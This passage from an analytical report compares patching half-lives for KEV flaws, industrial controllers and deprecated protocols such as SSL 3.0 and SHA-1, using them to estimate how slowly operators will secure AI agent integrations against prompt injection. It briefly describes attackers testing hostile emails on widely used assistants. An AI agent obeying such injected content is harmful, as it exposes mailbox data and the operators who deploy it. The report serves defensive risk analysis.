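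Securing an agent integration against prompt injection is more like replacing a certificate than installing a patch, because it takes more than an update and the danger may never have caused visible harm. Operators probably also lose more by acting, since a restricted mail assistant can do less, while a website with a new certificate works exactly as before. Only 10–27% of operators replaced a certificate within a month of the most famous software flaw of the decade, so expecting operators of agent integrations to respond faster would be optimistic.

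### What company records add

Most of the records from scanners inside companies are more recent than the OpenSSL studies.

Empirical Security took its half-life of 159 days, which looks like the worst of these measurements, from an older report, the second volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*. The figure covers flaws of every kind, most of which attackers never use. By Qualys's count, the KEV catalogue contained 1,517 of the roughly 315,000 flaws published by February 2026, or about one in 200. A firm that leaves a harmless flaw open for five months while it fixes a dangerous one may be setting its priorities correctly.

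Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers only flaws known to have been exploited (KEV flaws). It combines scanner records from more than 13,000 organisations to track what each one did about every KEV flaw found on its machines.

| | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Partly fixed | 50% | 58% |
| Not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
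| KEV flaws per organisation (median) | 11 | 16 |

Every measure got worse. Verizon says this is because firms had more to patch and no more capacity to patch it. Much of the evidence for this comes from Qualys, which counts one flaw on one machine as a finding. Its customers closed 480 million KEV findings in the latest reporting year, up from 285 million the year before, but 47 million were still open when the data ended, up from 11 million.

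Some of this growth may be old flaws that firms can now see. Verizon and Qualys both say that the number of organisations in the data changed little, so they attribute the extra findings to each firm having more flaws to fix. But a firm that installs the scanner on more of its machines will also produce more findings, even if it is no less secure. Qualys says elsewhere in its report that broader coverage contributed to the growth.

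### Nine days or 43 days?

While Verizon's median rose from 32 days to 43, Qualys's median of 9 days was the same in both years.

The two medians measure different things. Qualys counts each patched copy of a flaw separately, while Verizon's report counts a flaw as remediated only when the organisation has patched every copy. Suppose a firm finds a flaw on 20 laptops and one old server, then patches the laptops on day 9 and the server on day 43. Qualys records 21 repairs with a median of 9 days, and Verizon records one full repair that took 43 days. If the firm never patches the server, Qualys's median is still 9 days, and Verizon lists the flaw as "partly fixed", with no completion time.

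Verizon's 43-day figure leaves out unfinished work, which matters a great deal because firms had completely fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws. The half-life for clearing a flaw from a whole firm must therefore be longer than 43 days. It is unclear how much longer, partly because scanners found some of the flaws late in the year, leaving firms little time to fix them.

Qualys's survival curve includes findings that are still open. In the latest year, the share still open fell from 68% a week after the KEV listing to 35% after four weeks, and a smooth curve between those points gives a half-life of roughly 17 days. That is the fairest single estimate of how long one machine keeps a flaw that attackers are known to use, though it counts from the KEV listing rather than from disclosure. The later start probably explains much of why it is shorter than the 55 days in Verizon's 2024 study, which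 counted from the release of the patch.

The median repair time can also hold steady at 9 days while the backlog worsens, because it counts only completed repairs. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, points out that the share of findings still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35% while the median did not change.

Almost everyone who produced these numbers sells something related to them, and benefits if customers believe that patching is in crisis. Qualys, where Abbasi works, sells automated patching and concludes that manual patching has reached a hard limit. Tenable also contributed data to Verizon, and its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) uses the results to recommend "exposure management", which Tenable sells. Empirical Security offers to calculate half-lives for individual firms.

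The percentages themselves are probably sound. University researchers with no patching product to sell found the same fast start and stubborn remainder after Heartbleed. The claim of a hard limit deserves more suspicion. Verizon half-jokingly compares the limit to the speed of light, because firms have never managed to fix more than about 40% of findings in the first week after detection. But Qualys's own curves got considerably better at four weeks, from 45% open in the first year to 27% in the third, before they got worse again. (The first year may flatter that comparison, since the KEV catalogue was brand new and firms were still learning to use it.)

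### The flaws that stay for years

In Qualys's latest year, 9.7% of findings were still open 280 days after the KEV listing, and 9.0% after 364 days. At that pace, the remainder would take about two years to halve. A year earlier, the shares were 6.4% and 5.1%, which implies a halving time of a bit more than eight months. The comparison is rough, because CISA added some flaws late in each reporting year, so they could not be tracked for the full 364 days. But it shows that a plateau is rarely perfectly flat, and that its slope can change a lot from one year to the next. A forecast therefore needs a guess at how many systems will be left over and some slow rate at which they will be fixed.

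How long flaws stay unpatched depends heavily on the kind of machine. Qualys's median repair times for laptop and desktop software are consistently under 14 days, because firms have tools that install these patches automatically. Software that other systems depend on takes far longer to patch.

| Flaw | What it affects | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpoolFool | The Windows printing service | 13 | 62 |
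| Spring4Shell | A toolkit for building web applications | 49 | 266 |
| WebLogic flaw | Oracle's server for business applications | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE flaw | The operating system of Cisco network equipment | 232 | 263 |
| ActiveMQ flaw | A program that passes messages between other programs | 530 | 459 |

ActiveMQ is the extreme case, with the typical repair taking almost a year and a half even though attackers were using the flaw 15 days before its disclosure and it was in the KEV catalogue. These times appear to cover only completed repairs, so the real delays are probably longer.

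Qualys attributes the difference to the way firms run such systems. Staff have to schedule downtime, get approval for the change and often install the update by hand, and other software may stop working in the meantime. The median and average for Spring4Shell are far apart because most copies were fairly easy to deal with, but some were on forgotten servers or on machines that staff kept putting off fixing.

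Even on desktops, some machines stay vulnerable for a long time. Follina was a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected firm began with about 400 vulnerable machines and had 65 left after three months and 15 (about 4%) after a year. For the WinRAR flaw, about 15% of vulnerable machines remained after a year.

Attackers keep targeting old flaws. Verizon's partners detected attacks on 991 KEV flaws over a 12-month period. Almost half of those flaws were attacked nearly every day, and four fifths of that group dated from before 2024. A machine that stays unpatched can therefore face the same attacks long after the flaw's first week.

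An agent integration could be patched as quickly as the fastest systems in the table or as slowly as the slowest. An assistant on an employee's laptop may update itself overnight, like most desktop software. An agent that connects a company's customer records to its billing and mail systems is more like ActiveMQ, because other work depends on it and someone has to take responsibility for interrupting that work. The table covers only flaws that had a patch, so it doesn't show how long systems stay exposed to a flaw without one.

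## How long do industrial control systems stay vulnerable?

An industrial control system (ICS) is a set of computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, production lines and building systems. Within it, small rugged computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do most of the reading of sensors and switching of motors and valves. Most PLCs on the internet seem never to get a patch, whereas even the slowest server software in Qualys's records was typically patched in a year and a half.

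### Why operators patch slowly

Installing a patch normally means restarting the device, which Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos (2023), in *ICSPatch*, describe as a poor fit for industrial equipment. A refinery, for example, has to stop production to restart a device. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, write that operators usually put patches off until a scheduled production outage.

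Before the outage, somebody has to work out whether the patch is safe. Parsons, in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, says that this takes engineering analysis and close coordination with the engineers who run the process, because safety comes first. Plants also mix equipment from several vendors, and a vendor may certify its product only in particular configurations. Operators have had good reason to be careful. ENISA's *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (2013) quotes an official of ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, who said that 60% of the patches it saw in 2011 failed to fix the reported flaw. (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.)

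Many owners bought their control system from a system integrator, a contractor who combines parts from different makers. A patch may have to go through the integrator and then a maintenance firm before anyone installs it. *Better Safe Than Sorry*, a study by the network security vendor Forescout, found that integrators often deliver packaged units whose default setup exposes several devices to the internet. Forescout suspects that most owners of these units don't know about the exposure.

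Unpatched flaws also last longer in industrial systems because companies replace the hardware less often. They usually replace office computers within about five years. Industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a yearly survey by the security company Bitsight.

The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, considers it infeasible to patch everything in a plant. It advises operators to compare the cost of a patch with the cost of keeping attackers away from the equipment. This is reasonable advice for a well-isolated plant, but the measurements below come from internet scans, which cover equipment that is not isolated.

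### The wait for the vendor

Vendors took about 150 days on average to release a patch after a flaw was disclosed in 2015 and 2016, SecurityWeek reported in an article on flaws in operators' control screens. That average had barely improved in four years. The count probably began when a researcher told the vendor privately, in which case much of the 150 days is not remediation lag. But the wait still delays the repair, and a commentator in Information Security Buzz called it "just the first step". If a plant has one planned outage a year, the operator then waits another six months on average to install the patch. The total delay is about 11 months, even if the operator installs patches at every outage.

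A current average for how many days industrial control systems stay vulnerable is hard to find, but the share of known flaws with no vendor patch is better documented.

| Date | Flaws counted | Share without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 364 | more than 50% |
| April 2016 | 1,552 | 33% |
| September 2025 | those in CISA's industrial advisories | almost 30% |

The first row comes from a conference talk that ENISA cites, the second from the security company FireEye (2016), and the third from Umbelino, in *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting*. Some flaws in each count were probably new and got a patch later. Even so, progress since 2016 looks slight, and even a diligent operator has no patch to install for more than a quarter of the flaws.

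### How many devices get a patch within 60 days?

Wang and colleagues measured the operators' part of the delay, using three years of Shodan data on more than 100,000 internet-exposed devices. They counted how many devices moved to a patched version after a flaw was disclosed. Fewer than 30% did so within 60 days according to the abstract of their conference paper, but about 50% did according to the abstract of the journal version. Neither abstract explains the difference. At a constant patching rate, the 30% figure implies a half-life of 117 days and the 50% figure a half-life of 60 days.

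They also adapted the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to predict sales of a new product, to forecast patching. In its standard form the model is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have patched by time t, so 1 − F is the share yet to patch. The parameter p measures the influence of outside news, such as a vendor's advisory, and is constant from the first day. The parameter q measures the influence of imitation, and is multiplied by F because operators can only copy others who have already patched.

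The term in the first bracket, p + qF, is the hazard rate. If p is 0.3% a day and q is 1.2% a day, the hazard rate starts at 0.3% a day and reaches 0.9% once half the operators have patched. Patching therefore speeds up as it spreads, whereas on web servers it slowed down.

It makes sense that patching starts slowly if plants are waiting for an outage. If patching later speeds up, that is weak evidence that operators imitate each other. When many plants in an industry shut down for maintenance in the same month, they will patch at about the same time even if no operator knows about the others' patching.

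The equation also assumes that every eventual adopter acts in the end. To get a plateau, we have to add a ceiling m, the share of all devices that will ever get the patch:

S(t) = 1 − mF(t)

If m is 0.3, the share of vulnerable devices never falls below 70%, whatever p and q are. For industrial controllers, m matters much more than p or q.

### Following individual devices for four years

The best evidence on m comes from the 2020 paper *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, by Dodson, Beresford and Thomas. (Mirai is malware that took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and routers in 2016.) They tracked more than 10,000 devices from December 2015 to March 2020, using quarterly snapshots from Censys and Shodan's histories of individual addresses.

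The researchers identified devices by serial number or name instead of internet address, so they could recognise a device that had moved and notice when a different device appeared at an old address. Allen-Bradley and Siemens controllers report a serial number to anyone who queries them. Tridium building controllers, which run things like heating and ventilation, don't, but they do report a name that the installer usually chose. The researchers could identify about 90% of the Tridium devices, 80% of the Allen-Bradley devices and only 30% of the Siemens ones this way.

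The devices also report the version of their firmware, the software built into them, so an update shows up as the same fingerprint with a new version number.

| Devices and data source | Ever updated | Replaced | Always at one address | Online for over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tridium (Censys) | 29.6% | not measured | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Tridium (Shodan) | 22.3% | 5.7% | 82.7% | 53.7% |
| Allen-Bradley (Shodan) | 1.8% | 5.0% | 85.1% | 63.1% |
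| Siemens (Shodan) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 73.0% | 40.4% |

Most replacements had newer firmware, so replacing a device can have the same effect as patching it. Counting replacements makes little difference here, though. Adding the two columns gives at most 28% for Tridium on Shodan, 7% for Allen-Bradley and 2% for Siemens. The method misses replacements in which the new device gets a different address.

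If Tridium's 29.6% had accumulated at a constant rate over the whole period, the half-life would be more than eight years. The real half-life is probably shorter, because many devices were observed for only part of that time. The same calculation for Allen-Bradley gives more than a century, which is longer than the equipment will last.

Dodson and colleagues suggest that building controllers do better because they sit at the centre of a building's systems, so staff can more easily reach them and predict what an update will affect. A maintenance contract may also cover the whole building, which makes one firm responsible for installing updates and testing the result. The contract for a PLC may cover only that device or process, leaving nobody responsible for testing it with everything else. These explanations are guesses, but they fit the Heartbleed data, in which a few hosting companies clearly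 responsible for many servers did a lot of the patching.

Over 70% of the Tridium devices on Shodan had firmware with a critical flaw that could give an attacker full control. New equipment was also arriving exposed. Some devices in the scans ran a Tridium version released only in 2019.

An update would not have made most of these devices safe, because the industrial protocols they use to exchange commands generally accept instructions from anyone who can reach the device, without a password. The design itself is insecure, as it is in an AI integration open to prompt injection. The practical remedy is to take the device off the open internet or put protection in front of it.

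### Why the two studies disagree

Dodson and colleagues found lower update rates than Wang and colleagues (0.5–30% against 30–50%), even though they used a looser criterion. They counted any update made over a period of up to four years, while Wang and colleagues counted only updates to a patched version within 60 days.

One possible reason is that some of the tracked devices were online too briefly for anyone to update them. The table allows a check. Suppose that every update happened on a device that was online for over a year. Dividing the first column by the last then gives the highest possible share of those long-lived devices that got an update:

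- Tridium: 42% (Shodan) or 46% (Censys)
- Allen-Bradley: 2.9%
- Siemens: 1.2%

So short observation could explain a good part of the gap for building controllers, but almost none of it for PLCs.

The mix of products could explain more of the difference. Wang and colleagues covered about ten times as many devices as Dodson and colleagues, who studied three manufacturers. If the larger group included many products that get routine updates, as ordinary computers do, its average could be far higher than the figure for PLCs. The very large difference between Tridium and Siemens shows how much the product matters.

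Some recorded updates may also be errors caused by address changes, since a study without fingerprints could record an upgrade when a newer device takes over an older one's address. Between 15% and 41% of the devices that Dodson and colleagues tracked used more than one address over the years, so such errors are possible. However, they would have to be very common within 60-day windows to explain the whole gap.

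The evidence is not conclusive, but the lower figures are more trustworthy for PLCs because a serial number identifies a device much better than an address does. The 30–50% from Wang and colleagues is more plausible as an average over many kinds of equipment.

### How many systems are exposed?

Since disconnecting a device is the main remedy, the number still connected is a rough measure of progress. Early searches found about 8,000 devices in 2011, 13,500 in 2014 and 60,000 in 2016, but the search tools were improving quickly, so much of that growth may have come from better detection.

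Several groups have published later counts. For the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Kopriva (2024) compared the main scanning services in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) used Censys data to look for 17 industrial protocols on every port. Censys (2026) has published its own count.

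| Date | Exposed systems | Source and rule |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 120,000 | Forescout, Shodan's industrial label |
| 2020 | about 100,000 | Dodson and colleagues, tools of earlier studies |
| May 2021 | 74,000 to 81,000 | Kopriva, Censys and Shodan |
| January 2024 | 110,000 | Forescout, same rule as in 2017 |
| April 2024 | 62,000 to 111,000 | Kopriva, three scanning services |
| 2024–2025 | about 150,000 | Mladenov and colleagues, decoys included |
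| 2025 | about 180,000 | Umbelino, addresses per month, 15 protocols |
| Early 2026 | 134,000 | Censys, some likely fakes removed |

The figures in the middle column do not show a trend, because the counting rules change from row to row. It is safer to compare counts made under the same rule. Forescout's count fell by about 8% in six and a half years, while Kopriva's rose by about 30,000 in three years. Bitsight's rose by 12% in a year, which led Umbelino to warn of 200,000 exposed devices. It then peaked in January 2025 and settled at around 170,000 on the same 13 protocols. Censys's rose by 4% between 2024 and early 2026. Overall, the number of exposed systems has been roughly flat for years.

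The rules for counting exposed industrial systems can change the total more than the trend does. In April 2024, Censys's broad industrial label returned 237,200 systems. When Kopriva restricted the search to devices that used common industrial protocols, such as Modbus, the same service returned 106,200. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* gives more than 40,000 devices in the United States, or 18,000 if building controls are excluded. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) cites a 2024 figure of 19.6 million exposed "devices and services" on 1.77 million addresses.

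An open port is poor evidence that a device is industrial. On one day in June 2019, Shodan returned 55,989 results for a port that Allen-Bradley controllers use. Dodson and colleagues could read only 8,501 of the replies as the controllers' protocol.

Honeypots, which are decoys that imitate vulnerable systems so that their owners can watch attackers, inflate counts of industrial systems. Mladenov and colleagues identified likely decoys from signs such as an implausible number of open ports, known honeypot signatures and the kind of network they were on. These likely decoys made up about 15% of the apparent industrial systems in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025, and as much as 92% for some protocols. Wang and colleagues had identified only 1,174 decoys alongside their 100,766 devices.

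If the total stayed near 150,000, the rise in the share of decoys from 15% to 25% added about 15,000 decoys in nine months. That is three times the growth Censys measured over about two years, so undetected decoys could easily make a real decline look like an increase. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026) reported the figure Censys first published for early 2026, which was 138,000. After Censys removed hosts that were probably not real industrial devices, the growth since 2024 fell from 7% to 4%.

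Gaps in scan coverage make the counts too low. An earlier study found about half of the devices using BACnet, a protocol for building systems, on ports that many scans skip. Forescout points out that Shodan's industrial label also leaves out more than 100,000 cellular routers from a family that Forescout had studied.

Bitsight's method may count some devices more than once, because it adds up the addresses seen in a month and, according to Umbelino, industrial devices change address often. Dodson and colleagues found that most of the devices they studied kept one address for years. The two findings may both be right, since they cover different products and periods, and a minority of devices that move frequently could produce many extra addresses. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026) also found exposed hosts in blocks of neighbouring addresses, which is how several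 devices at one site would look from outside. A count of owners would therefore be lower than any figure in the table.

A steady total can also hide large changes in individual countries. In Forescout's data, the number of exposed devices fell from nearly 56,000 to 30,000 in the United States but rose by 82% in Spain and 58% in Italy. The US decline implies a half-life of about seven years, with new devices included in the counts. The actual decline may be slower, since Shadowserver, another scanning service, found a much smaller recent decline in the US than Shodan did, as Kopriva notes.

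### Is it rational to leave them exposed?

Dodson and colleagues argued that owners who leave their devices exposed may be making a sensible choice. A basic security appliance can cost as much as the controller it protects, and an owner usually needs one at each end of the connection and someone to maintain them. In 2020 there was little evidence that a small, obscure site would be harmed by going without this protection.

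A network of 120 realistic decoys in 22 countries recorded about 80,000 interactions in roughly a year. Around 1,000 of these tried to change how equipment behaved. Nine used an industrial protocol, and the rest were variants of Mirai trying to log in to a decoy router. A search of 70 million posts on cybercrime forums found fewer than 30 relevant threads, and no Mirai-infected addresses were found scanning for industrial devices.

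Criminals had better targets than industrial controllers. The largest group of exposed devices from one manufacturer numbered fewer than 10,000, compared with billions of phones and computers. An attacker would have to buy test equipment, perhaps for thousands of dollars, and learn how it worked. The controllers held no valuable data, and a plant could replace a locked controller as it would a broken one. The security company Dragos (2021) knew of real-world use of only 10% of published methods for attacking industrial systems, though it thought this was an underestimate.

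Attacks have since become more common. In November 2023 a group linked to Iran, calling itself Cyber Av3ngers, defaced the screens of PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. Forescout reports that the victims included a water authority in Pennsylvania, a brewery and an aquarium, and that at least one site, in Ireland, lost service for two days. The attackers probably connected through an open port, and the devices had a default password. Forescout thinks the attackers worked by hand and could have hit every exposed device of this type with a simple script.

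More serious attacks followed. Umbelino describes FrostyGoop and Fuxnet, two families of malware from 2024 built to disable industrial equipment. According to a joint US advisory relayed in VPNCentral's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* (2026), attacks on Rockwell controllers since March 2026 have disrupted operations and cost victims money. Allen-Bradley is a Rockwell brand, so these controllers are related to the devices that almost nobody updated. In July, CISA warned of attacks on controllers at water utilities (Gartner, 2026, *CISA Alert*). Hackers linked to Iran also shut down a small British power generator for four days that month, according to a newspaper report relayed in *427 or 4 Devices?* (Cheek, 2026). By November, *What Refrigerator Hacks Reveal About ICS Exposure* (Lake, 2026) was describing waves of attacks on refrigerators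 across Europe.

Dodson and colleagues mostly explained why criminals would not attack for profit, and that explanation has held up fairly well. Several of the best-documented campaigns have been political. A political attacker doesn't need a large population of identical devices or a way to collect a ransom, and a defaced screen at a small water company may be enough. Their argument that industrial expertise is expensive has weakened, because an intruder may be able to get in without knowing any industrial protocol. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from Censys's data that more than 80% of exposed industrial hosts also run an ordinary service, such as a web server.

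Whether an owner should act now depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose, with invented figures, that protecting a remote pump costs $4,000 over ten years and a successful attack would cost the owner $50,000. Protection pays for itself if the chance of a successful attack over the decade is above 8%, or about 0.8% a year. At that rate, there would be more than 1,000 successful attacks a year across the 134,000 exposed hosts. There seem to be far fewer known victims, although many victims may not report attacks. On these figures, the average owner could still justify doing nothing.

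Some owners face much more risk than average. In late 2023, Unitronics controllers were much more likely to be attacked than other brands, and their owners could hardly have predicted this from the general rate of attacks. The $50,000 also counts only the owner's losses. When a water system stops, its customers bear much of the loss, so a choice that is rational for the owner can be bad for the town.

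Waiting is more defensible if the owner can react quickly once attacks begin. Owners can't patch quickly when the next outage is months away, but they can sometimes disconnect the device. The number of exposed Unitronics controllers fell from over 1,800 to 937 between November 2023 and early February 2024. That is unusually fast by industrial standards, but it happened after the attacks and left about half the devices online. It also did little to reduce the total number of exposed industrial devices. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that neither disclosures nor hacking campaigns have reduced exposure much.

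Operators of agent integrations can make the same calculation today, and many will probably wait, as plant owners did. But agents mostly lack the conditions that protected industrial devices from criminals. An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant that thousands of companies use and test a hostile email on it without special equipment. The mailbox may also contain data worth selling.

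## How long do insecure protocols survive after a safer replacement exists?

A protocol is a set of rules that lets two programs communicate. If the rules themselves are unsafe, the fix is to switch to a safer protocol. Prompt injection is also a design weakness, so old protocols may be a better guide to agent integrations than OpenSSL bugs such as Heartbleed. The comparison is discouraging, because operators patched most servers open to Heartbleed within a month, but some servers still accept an encryption protocol that has had a safer replacement since 1996.

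Most of the evidence concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts "https" connections, and its predecessor SSL. SSL 2.0 appeared in 1995, SSL 3.0 in 1996, TLS 1.0 in 1999, TLS 1.1 in 2006, TLS 1.2 in 2008 and TLS 1.3 in 2018.

### Why both ends have to change

A browser opens a connection by telling the server which protocol versions it supports, and the server picks one of them. A new version therefore works only once both ends support it. An old version stays usable until one end disables it, and that end can then no longer connect to anyone who has nothing newer.

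So both sides keep the old version, and this endangers even people with up-to-date software. The POODLE attack on SSL 3.0, which Google published in October 2014, worked like this:

1. A browser and a server both support TLS, but also accept SSL 3.0 for the sake of older partners.
2. An attacker on the network between them disrupts the browser's attempts to connect with TLS.
3. The browser tries again with SSL 3.0, in case the server is too old for anything else.
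4. The attacker uses a flaw in SSL 3.0's encryption to decrypt parts of the traffic.

Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment* reports scans of about 560,000 encrypted sites among the million most popular. When the attack became public, 96.9% of these sites accepted SSL 3.0, but only 1,186 (0.2%) supported nothing newer. By still supporting SSL 3.0 for those few sites, browser makers were leaving all their users open to the attack.

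Browser makers had a reason to hesitate, though. Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Coming of Age* that users may switch browsers if a site stops working in one but still works in another. Their study tracked TLS use over six years and 319 billion connections, mostly from North American universities and research networks.

Website owners have the same worry about old browsers and phones. Android 2.3, an early version of Google's phone software, supported nothing newer than TLS 1.0. In 2018 it still ran on 0.3% of the devices that connected to Google's app store, which could be six million phones, given more than two billion Android devices worldwide. Other old devices are harder to foresee. A reader of Kopriva's *Old TLS versions* (2021) described a postal meter that stopped working because a firewall interfered with TLS 1.0, so the reader made an exception for it.

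Careful operators keep old versions too. The most popular sites patched Heartbleed the fastest, but TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols* describes a survey by the network company F5 that found the top 100 sites were more likely than less popular sites to accept SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1. Popular sites have more visitors with old devices, and their owners presumably don't want to lose those visitors.

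### What is still out there

| Protocol | Weakness known | Safer replacement | Formal retirement | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telnet | by 1995 | SSH, 1995 | none | about 800,000 exposed systems, January 2026 |
| SSL 2.0 | soon after February 1995 | SSL 3.0, November 1996 | March 2011 | 145,000 web servers, December 2025 |
| SSL 3.0 | October 2014 (POODLE) | TLS 1.0, January 1999 | June 2015 | just over 1 million web servers, December 2025 |
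| TLS 1.0 | 2011 (the BEAST attack) | TLS 1.1, April 2006 | March 2021 | about 22% of addresses that answer on the web port, December 2024 |
| SHA-1 certificates | 2005 | SHA-2, 2002 | no new ones after January 2016 | about 300,000 hosts, around the end of 2016; browsers now reject them |
| Modbus | has no security functions | OPC UA, 2008 | none | no separate count; over 100,000 addresses for all industrial systems, December 2025 |

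Telnet lets people log in to a machine remotely but sends everything, including the password, unencrypted. TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* (2026) reports the Telnet count, which comes from Shadowserver. The SSL and industrial counts are Shodan data from Kopriva's *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025* (2025), and the TLS share is from Kopriva's *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (2024). That 22% is roughly 30 million addresses, since Shodan found between 124 and 166 million during the year.

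The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, formally retires SSL and TLS versions by issuing a document, but it can't switch them off. Kopriva's *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday* (2025) counted almost 423,000 addresses that still accepted SSL 2.0 on some port, nearly 14 years after its retirement. Böck's *IETF formally deprecates TLS 1.0 and 1.1* (2021) described the IETF's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2021) as writing down what was already common practice.

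A server that accepts an old protocol version rarely uses it, because the client and server normally settle on the newest version they share. In March 2018, 88% of the 150,000 sites in Qualys's SSL Pulse survey accepted TLS 1.0 (quoted in DigiCert, 2018), but Kotzias and colleagues saw it in only 2.8% of connections in February 2018. Almost 25% of servers accepted SSL 3.0, which was used in less than 0.01% of connections.

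A new protocol version can spread quickly while old ones remain in use. Holz, Amann and colleagues (2019), in *The Era of TLS 1.3*, found an uptake "unprecedented for any TLS version" and attributed much of it to hosting companies and content delivery networks, which serve websites on behalf of their owners. These companies could add TLS 1.3 to many sites at once without cutting off any users.

So these server counts overstate the danger. A server that accepts SSL 3.0 poses little risk to someone whose browser rejects it. Some risk remains, because an attack called DROWN used servers' support for SSL 2.0 to decrypt other people's TLS connections, and Kotzias and colleagues think somebody could find a similar use for SSL 3.0. Kopriva's more practical concern is that any machine old enough to accept SSL 2.0 probably has other serious flaws.

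### A bug and a design flaw on the same servers

SSL 3.0 has the longest record of these protocols.

| Date | Share of servers that accept SSL 3.0 | Implied half-life since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 97% | |
| September 2015 | 45% | 10 months |
| May 2018 | 25% | about 3 years |
| March 2021 | 7% | 19 months |

In 2025 the number of web servers that accepted the protocol fell from almost 2 million to just over 1 million, a half-life of about a year. The half-lives are rough because the first three rows come from Censys's scans and the rest of the data comes from Shodan. Many of the servers were also new since 2014, so the figures count all servers that accepted the protocol at each date rather than following one group of servers over time.

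Heartbleed is a good comparison because it became public only six months before POODLE and affected the same kind of server. Between the first internet-wide scan in April 2014 and May 2018, the share of servers vulnerable to it fell from 5.9% to 0.32%, a reduction of 95%. SSL 3.0 support fell by about 74% in nearly the same period. Some servers had already been patched before the first Heartbleed scan, so the real gap was probably wider. But by 2018 operators had much less reason to worry about SSL 3.0, because browsers no longer used it. Some of the difference between the two declines must therefore reflect the lower danger of leaving SSL 3.0 enabled, not just the difficulty of migration.

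Support for SSL 3.0 has kept falling, whereas the number of servers open to Heartbleed leveled off in the spring of 2014. One likely reason is that newer software no longer includes SSL 3.0, so replacing an old machine removes the protocol even if the owner isn't thinking about security. This process is slow, but it also works for owners who never patch.

### When browser makers set a date

The issuer of a website's certificate signs a short fingerprint of it rather than the whole certificate. For years, issuers usually computed that fingerprint with SHA-1. If an attacker could create two certificates with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, the issuer's signature on the harmless one would also be valid for the other, and the attacker could impersonate a website.

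Cryptographers had known for more than eleven years that SHA-1 was weak when InfoQ published *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates* (2016). According to *19.5 percent of https sites trigger browser warning*, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had agreed that issuers would create no SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 and that browsers would trust none after 1 January 2017.

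| Date | SHA-1's share of Firefox connections |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | 3.5% |
| October 2016 | 0.8% |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | 0.09% |
| 24 February 2017 | Firefox rejects SHA-1 for all users |

The first two shares come from Mozilla (2016), which makes Firefox, and the third from Mozilla's *SHA 1*. The half-life was a little over two months between May and October, and then a month or less. This migration sped up as the deadline approached, whereas patching usually slows down over time. Almost everyone had already moved when researchers announced the first practical forgery of a SHA-1 fingerprint, one day before the final cut-off. Mozilla published *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) the same day as the announcement.

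Certificates also expire, which helped a lot. Once issuers stopped making SHA-1 certificates, the old ones disappeared even if their owners did nothing but renew. In *One million SSL certificates still using "insecure" SHA-1 algorithm*, Mutton (2015) reported that one million were still in use in October 2015. By January 2017 the number was about 130,000, or 1.0% of the 13 million certificates in a survey by the internet research company Netcraft (PKI Consortium, 2017).

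One estimate is about 35 times higher than Netcraft's. Dark Reading's *As deadline looms 35 percent of web sites still rely on SHA-1* (2016) reported a scan of 11 million websites by the security vendor Venafi, weeks before the deadline. Netcraft counted certificates and Venafi counted websites, and one certificate can cover many sites, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. Venafi may have included certificates that browsers had never trusted. The Firefox figures are the best measure of what visitors encountered, and they are far closer to Netcraft's. Mozilla found that many of the roughly 300,000 hosts that still had SHA-1 certificates were payment systems that no browser visits, so browsers could not push them to switch.

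TLS 1.0 took longer to remove. Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) gave 17 months' notice that Firefox would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2020, and Apple, Google and Microsoft made similar announcements. The notice seems to have had little effect. TLS 1.0's share of Firefox connections fell from 0.65–1% in October 2018 to 0.46–0.68% about a year later, a half-life of around 20 months. Between 2012 and 2018, with no deadline, its share of the traffic that Kotzias and colleagues recorded had halved about every 14 months.

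In March 2020, when Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla planned to remove TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from their browsers, more than 850,000 websites still supported nothing newer than TLS 1.1, according to Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* (2020). They included the sites of major banks and governments. Mozilla had said in 2019 that the remaining use was "much higher than we would ordinarily tolerate", but it went ahead because it trusted the other three companies to do the same. With all four acting together, users who found a site broken could not switch to another mainstream browser to reach it.

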